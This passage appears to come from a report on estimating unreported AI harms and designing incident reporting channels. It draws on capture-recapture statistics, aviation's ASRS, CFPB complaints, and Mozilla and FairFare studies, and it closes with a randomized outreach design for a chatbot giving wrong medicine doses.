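The two lists contain 680 different harms, so 4,320 would be on neither. Because only 20 cases are on both lists, the 95% range from chance alone is about 2,900 to 6,700.

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which applied the method to two medical databases, gives four conditions for it to work. The population must be clearly defined, researchers must be able to match cases reliably, the lists must not depend on each other, and every case must have the same chance of getting onto each list. AI harms will usually violate the last of these, because some are easy for both users and software to notice. Here is an example with 10,000 harms:

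| | Obvious harms | Subtle harms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Reported by users | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Found by the search | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| On both lists | 32 | about 1 | about 33 |

The lists are as long as before, but the formula now gives about 3,000, less than a third of the true number. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) mentions a similar problem in cancer registries, which often compare death certificates with hospital records, both of which are more likely to include severe cases.

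The error can also go the other way. If most complaints came from Portuguese speakers and the search worked best in English, few cases would be on both lists and the estimate would be too high. Investigators can't tell from the two lists which way the estimate is wrong, because that depends on the cases missing from both. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three sources, which allow some checks on whether the sources depend on each other. News reports, lawsuits and incident databases would be a poor choice because they copy from one another.

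Sun and colleagues recommend giving a range that reflects how strongly the lists might be linked. They measure the link with an odds ratio, which is 1 if being on one list makes no difference to the odds of being on the other:

harms on neither list = odds ratio × (only on first list × only on second list) ÷ on both lists

In the first example, 180 harms are only in the reports and 480 only in the search. An odds ratio of 1 gives the original 4,320 unseen harms. If the investigator thinks the ratio could be as high as 3, up to 12,960 are unseen, and the total lies between 5,000 and about 13,600. That range is wide, but it reflects the investigator's uncertainty better than 5,000 alone. Whatever the odds ratio, the estimate leaves out harms that had no chance of getting onto either list, such as those that leave no trace in the logs and that victims don't connect with AI.

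The method has also been tested on AI agents' incomplete activity logs. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) found that the estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 test runs, but that the method failed without warning when its conditions did not hold.

### Harm outside the logs, and the price of looking

Many harms happen after the chat ends and leave no trace in its log, like the stroke in the Porto example or what the girls in Almendralejo went through at school. A company could learn more by asking a random sample of users, with their consent, what they did next. For instance, a week after users asked about a medicine, it could ask whether they had changed the dose. It would still need surveys or medical records to find harmed people who had never used the product.

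Some systems, such as open-weight models that people run on their own computers, have no central log. Some organisations have agreements that the AI company won't keep their data. In these cases, test accounts and surveys may be the only ways to study harm.

Where logs exist, reading them intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong and may be describing the worst moments of their lives. It can also distort the count. If users learn that staff may read flagged chats, some will stop mentioning suicide or switch to a model on their own computer. The company's estimate of suicidal users would then fall even though no fewer people were suicidal.

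Reading a sample of conversations intrudes on far fewer people than searching all of them. A company that samples 100,000 conversations out of 100 million can measure a problem that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 while leaving 99.9% unread. But the sample will miss most of the people who are in danger at the time, so a company that also wants to help them has to search the rest.

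## How should reporting channels and outreach be designed?

Logs don't show what happens after a chat ends, so investigators also need reports, including from people who currently send none. A better channel or a visit to a neglected community can get those people to report, but it also makes the number of reports harder to interpret.

### Turning single reports into evidence

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people report problems they have had with a particular AI system. The operator of the scheme combines the reports over time to work out what the system is doing and to whom. Certain results trigger an action, such as restoring an earlier version of the model. In June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI.

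One of their examples is a hospital that uses an AI scribe to write up appointments. A doctor who corrects one wrong note about a pregnancy complication may not think it important. If 20 doctors report similar mistakes, the hospital can warn its maternity staff and ask the developer for a fix. Because all the reports concern one system, the hospital can also look up the exposure, which is the number of notes the scribe wrote.

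The choice of who runs the scheme affects both what it can find out and what happens next:

| Who runs it | What they know | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | How many people use the system and when it changed | Fix or withdraw the model | May narrow the scope, ignore the results or keep them private |
| A client, such as the hospital | How its staff use the system and what happened to patients | Restrict its use and press the developer | Sees only its own cases |
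| An outside body, such as a regulator or charity | Little beyond the reports | Publish, sue or, if it is a regulator, enforce | May be unknown to the public or run out of money |

Most people complain to the business they dealt with, as the American fraud victims did. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A client such as the insurer in the Porto example therefore has to pass reports on to the firm that built the model.

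Wei and Heim studied nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Several use more than one reporting channel. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for people in different jobs, from pilots to airport staff. The US Coast Guard instead offers a single point of contact, which forwards reports of chemical spills to one agency and railway accidents to another. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining compulsory reports from companies with voluntary and public ones, because each kind alone has gaps.

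Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, apply the single-contact idea to AI. Their online form lets someone send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. They built it because many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. A parent or a patient is even less likely to know. They have not yet measured whether the form brings in more reports.

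### Whom each choice lets in

| Choice | Whom it helps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A button in the product | Users who notice a problem during a chat | Useless to people who never had an account |
| A public website or phone line | Non-users, relatives and former users | Few people may know it exists |
| No name required | People who fear an employer, the police or their family | Investigators can't ask questions later |
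| Reports by relatives, teachers or doctors | Children, people with delusions and people who have died | The affected person may not have agreed |
| Several languages | People who can't describe the problem in English | Needs staff who can judge the replies |
| Free text | People whose problem fits no category | Hard to count |
| Fixed questions | People with little time | Misses problems the designers didn't expect |
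| Payment | People who can't afford to give up an hour | Rewards invented reports |
| Proof required | Professionals who keep records | Shuts out people who have lost the chat |
| An answer to every reporter | People who think reporting is pointless | Takes staff time |

Only three of the 12 forms that Longpre and colleagues compared allow anonymous reports. Fear of being identified is a main reason people stay silent, according to Wei and Heim, and a lack of confidentiality may also change which kinds of incidents people report. But anonymous reports are harder to check. One compromise would be to give each reporter a code that lets them read the investigator's questions and reply without giving a name.

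Reporting forms range from seven to 53 fields. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the person accessed it, yet most forms ask only for the model. A report button in the product could fill in most of these details automatically. The FLARE-AI form, which is on a public site, requires six answers and shows further questions only if they are relevant.

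Some problems need to be described in free text. Dai and colleagues imagine someone reporting that the model has been telling their partner for two weeks that they are a "chosen one". A form that requires the harmful reply would not accept this report, and a form open only to the user would exclude the person who noticed the problem. Forms should also record harm to non-users. The sample form by Sidhu and colleagues has separate fields for the number of users and non-users affected, so an investigator could count cases like that of the girls in Almendralejo.

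Staff should usually accept a report first and ask for proof afterward. If the report involves sexual images of children, including fake ones, they should not ask for the images, because sending them may be a crime. The FLARE-AI form directs such cases to the appropriate authorities instead.

Paying for each report worked only briefly in drug safety. A flat fee for an interview might be better, since the reporter would earn the same whether the harm was large or small. Dai and colleagues treat the effects of payment and of publishing running totals as open questions. Totals could reassure people that others have had the same experience, but they could also stimulate extra reports of whichever problem is already the most reported.

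### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed in the United States. A United Airlines crew had experienced a similar problem two months earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines. The FAA responded in 1975 with a reporting programme. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the programme had received no reports after six months. General Aviation News (2012) explains that pilots wouldn't admit mistakes to the FAA because it could take away their licences.

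The pilots' union told the FAA that somebody else had to receive the reports. The FAA chose NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days escapes a fine or suspension, unless the case involves a crime or an accident, or the FAA has found another violation by the pilot in the previous five years.

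Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then removes the pilot's name, sends the strip that carried the name back to the pilot as proof of the report, and destroys the original. If the report describes a hazard, NASA alerts someone who can fix it. After one such alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

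By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports. Pilots have good reason to use it because it protects them, they can trust the recipient, and hazards get fixed.

The totals still don't measure how safe flying is. Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. They fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many flights. A reference article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that people often treat the reports as a statistically valid dataset when they are not. The promise of immunity probably also affects which reports are filed, since a pilot who may have broken a rule has more to gain from reporting than one who only saw a hazard.

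The system is difficult to copy. NASA also runs a version for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the system would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely, harms occur in many industries, and there are almost no unions to help run it.

Legal protection seems most useful for people who could be blamed, such as an engineer who left a test environment open or a nurse who relied on a chatbot's dose. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Allan Brooks did not need immunity, but he did need somebody to read what he sent.

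### What three public schemes changed

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus to the company concerned, which has to respond. In 2025 it forwarded 97% of them within a day, and companies responded on time to 99.6%, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). A timely response isn't always helpful, but people who complain to AI companies can't be sure of getting one.

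The scheme concentrates on settling individual complaints. Dai and colleagues knew of no law or enforcement action that had resulted from the database as a whole, although academics had found worrying patterns in it. But the Consumer Federation of America (2026) calls it an early warning system for state attorneys general and other state regulators. Both could be right if states use the complaints to choose whom to investigate and rarely say so.

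In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing consumers' written accounts of their complaints. It argued that the accounts had little public use, could mislead readers, and harmed companies' reputations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026). The database will continue, but outsiders will no longer see the text, where they might have spotted problems that fit none of the database's categories.

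Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) is based on 37,380 volunteers who installed RegretsReporter, a browser extension for reporting YouTube videos they regretted watching. Only 1,662 of them sent a report, but the extension also counted how many videos the others watched. Mozilla could therefore calculate the rate of reports, which was 11.0 per 10,000 videos in countries where English is the main language and 17.5 elsewhere.

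That difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that YouTube served worse videos outside the English-speaking world. Volunteers in Brazil or Germany may have been more willing to report, and Mozilla acknowledges that cultural differences in reporting could have contributed. Mozilla could have tested this by showing volunteers in each country similar videos and counting how many they reported. The figures are also grouped by country, so an English speaker in Berlin counts towards Germany's rate.

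According to the project's Shorty Awards entry, Mozilla aimed its adverts only at desktop users, who could install the extension at once. This narrowed the group further, because people who watch YouTube only on a phone were unlikely to take part. YouTube responded publicly to the findings but never disclosed whether they had led it to change its recommendations.

*FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) produced a clearer result with far fewer people. The researchers worked with a union of ride-hailing drivers in Colorado, where a bill to make the companies more open had failed in 2023. Some organisers blamed the defeat on lobbyists who could cite internal company data, while the union had only anecdotes and screenshots. The union and the researchers first considered studying bonus offers, but drivers would have had to photograph each offer within 15 to 30 seconds, often while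 driving. An organiser suggested measuring the share of each fare that the company kept instead.

The tool collected records of more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers. Drivers supplied their past trips without having to pick out the bad ones, so selection depended mainly on who decided to join. This is an advantage over complaints, but 45 drivers who work with a union may not be typical, however many trips each supplies. Organisers told Calacci and colleagues that the data had influenced the wording and passage of Colorado's Senate Bill 24-75, which requires more disclosure. The organisers are informed but not impartial, and nobody can tell whether the bill would have passed without the data.

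A similar tool for chatbots could ask volunteers to donate all their chats from a given month. Investigators would then see the good conversations along with the bad, although people with the most private chats would probably decline.

### Outreach changes the count

Suppose a company visits Portuguese-speaking families to ask about its health chatbot, and reports from them rise tenfold. The chatbot may be no more dangerous than before. To interpret the rise, an investigator needs a record of which families the company contacted, when and how. It also helps to ask some people who did not report whether anything happened to them.

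If the company visits Portuguese speakers but not English speakers, it can't tell from their report counts which group is worse off. It should either contact both groups in the same way or compare them with a survey that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to report. As in drug safety, reports will probably fall again when the visits stop.

Suppose a company suspects that its chatbot gives parents wrong doses of children's medicines when it answers in Portuguese, but its own tests are inconclusive. To investigate, it finds 40 clinics that serve Portuguese-speaking families.

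1. Before it contacts anyone, the company promises that three confirmed wrong doses of the same medicine will make it stop the chatbot from giving doses of that medicine in any clinic's area until it has fixed the fault.
2. It picks 20 clinics at random. Their staff hand out a leaflet in Portuguese and help parents to report by phone or on paper. The other 20 clinics start three months later.
3. Each leaflet carries the clinic's code, so the company knows which visit produced a report without recording the parent's name.
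4. A pharmacist checks each report against the chat or, if the parent has lost it, puts the same question to the chatbot many times.
5. After three months, interviewers question 1,000 randomly chosen parents in each group, whether or not they reported anything.

The questions in the last step need careful wording. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that some questions in a survey of pilots were vague and others asked for facts that pilots probably wouldn't have known. Parents may not know that a dose was wrong either. Interviewers should ask what the chatbot told them, look at the chat if possible, and let a pharmacist judge whether the dose was wrong.

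The results might look like this:

| | Contacted clinics | Waiting clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who use the chatbot | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Parents given a wrong dose | 200 | 200 |
| Share who report it | 20% | 2% |
| Confirmed reports | 40 | 4 |

The clinics that received the outreach first were chosen at random, so the two groups should have had about the same number of wrong doses. The tenfold gap in reports therefore shows that the outreach worked. The company should still look at each clinic separately, since one keen nurse could account for half the reports. An investigator who saw only the total, which rose from eight in the previous three months to 44, might conclude that the chatbot had become more than five times as dangerous.

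If the contacted clinics had sent no more reports than the others, either the outreach had failed or there was little to report. The survey could show which. In this example, it should find about 20 affected parents among the 1,000 surveyed in each group, which would imply about 200 in each whole group, with a 95% range of roughly 120 to 310.

The survey is better than the reports for counting cases, but the reports are still useful. They arrive during the three months instead of at the end, and 40 detailed cases are more likely than 20 to show which medicines and wordings cause the error. If the company already knows the doses are wrong, it should fix them at once instead of running the experiment.

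### Objections and replies

Making a channel easier for harmed people to use also makes it easier for everyone else. According to the CFPB, complaints about credit reports rose from just over 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. The bureau blames firms that charge to clean up credit records, influencers who urge followers to complain, and AI tools. Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026) describes the bureau's warning that the data are no longer reliable and that questionable complaints delay genuine ones.

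Some of the growth was probably genuine. The three big credit bureaus closed 1.3 million complaints with a correction or other non-monetary relief in 2024, and 2.1 million in 2025. But relief doesn't prove a complaint was justified. An expert quoted in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* says credit repair firms clog the bureaus' investigations to get accurate but unfavourable entries removed.

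The CFPB now makes people read pages of warnings, declare that their complaint is true and prove who they are, according to American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. Consumer advocates object in NCLC's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* that the warnings discourage people from complaining. Suppose 200 of 1,000 complaints are genuine, and the new requirements deter 90% of the false ones and half the genuine ones. The genuine share rises from 20% to 56%, but 100 people with a real problem no longer complain, and they probably differ from the 100 who still do.

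A better first step is to accept everything and have staff check a random sample. If they could reliably tell true complaints from false ones, checking 1,000 would give the genuine share to within about three percentage points, even among five million complaints. The sample could also show whether any automated filter was rejecting good reports, as it can in bounty triage. Sampling works less well when only the company complained about can check the complaints. The CFPB developed its reforms with the three credit bureaus, which have an interest in fewer complaints. Matias and Zhang want strong standards for documenting and minimising such conflicts of interest in AI incident reporting.

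Organised campaigns are harder to judge because they can be truthful. They range from outreach, such as a union urging its members to report a fault, to fraud, such as a competitor paying for invented reports. Investigators can keep both sets of reports, record where they came from, and check whether the pattern holds without them. Mozilla excluded two volunteers who had sent 231 and 109 reports, when the next most active had sent 65.

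Cost is a serious obstacle. NASA's system receives about 408 reports per working day and employs experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics to read them. A proposal at the CFPB would leave its complaints team 40% smaller than at the start of 2025, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). Small outside projects can disappear, as happened to UberCheats, a browser extension that checked drivers' pay. A scheme can save money by investigating only a sample of its reports in depth. Developers could also pay into a common fund controlled by an outside body, so no single company could end the scheme by withdrawing.

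Reports about chatbots can reveal illnesses, affairs and crimes, and a list of the people contacted in an immigrant neighbourhood could endanger them if the wrong people obtained it. Aviation reporting programs destroy the names, which protects pilots but prevents anyone from asking them a question a year later. The clinic codes in the plan above would avoid a central list of families, though the interviewers would still need names for a while.

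Reporting also takes effort from people who may be ill or grieving. Investigators can reduce the burden by taking what they need from logs, with permission, and by letting a relative or doctor help. They should avoid making a bereaved parent repeat the story to the developer, the client and the regulator. FairFare's researchers set a good precedent by changing topic to avoid a question that would have been dangerous for drivers to answer.

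People may do all this and see nothing change. Dai and colleagues distinguish schemes in which reports have no effect, schemes in which the operator considers them but need not act, and schemes in which certain results lead to action by default. The promise about three wrong doses belongs in the last category. A company could still break that promise or quietly reclassify the third case, so an outside body should receive a copy of every report and be free to announce when the threshold is reached.
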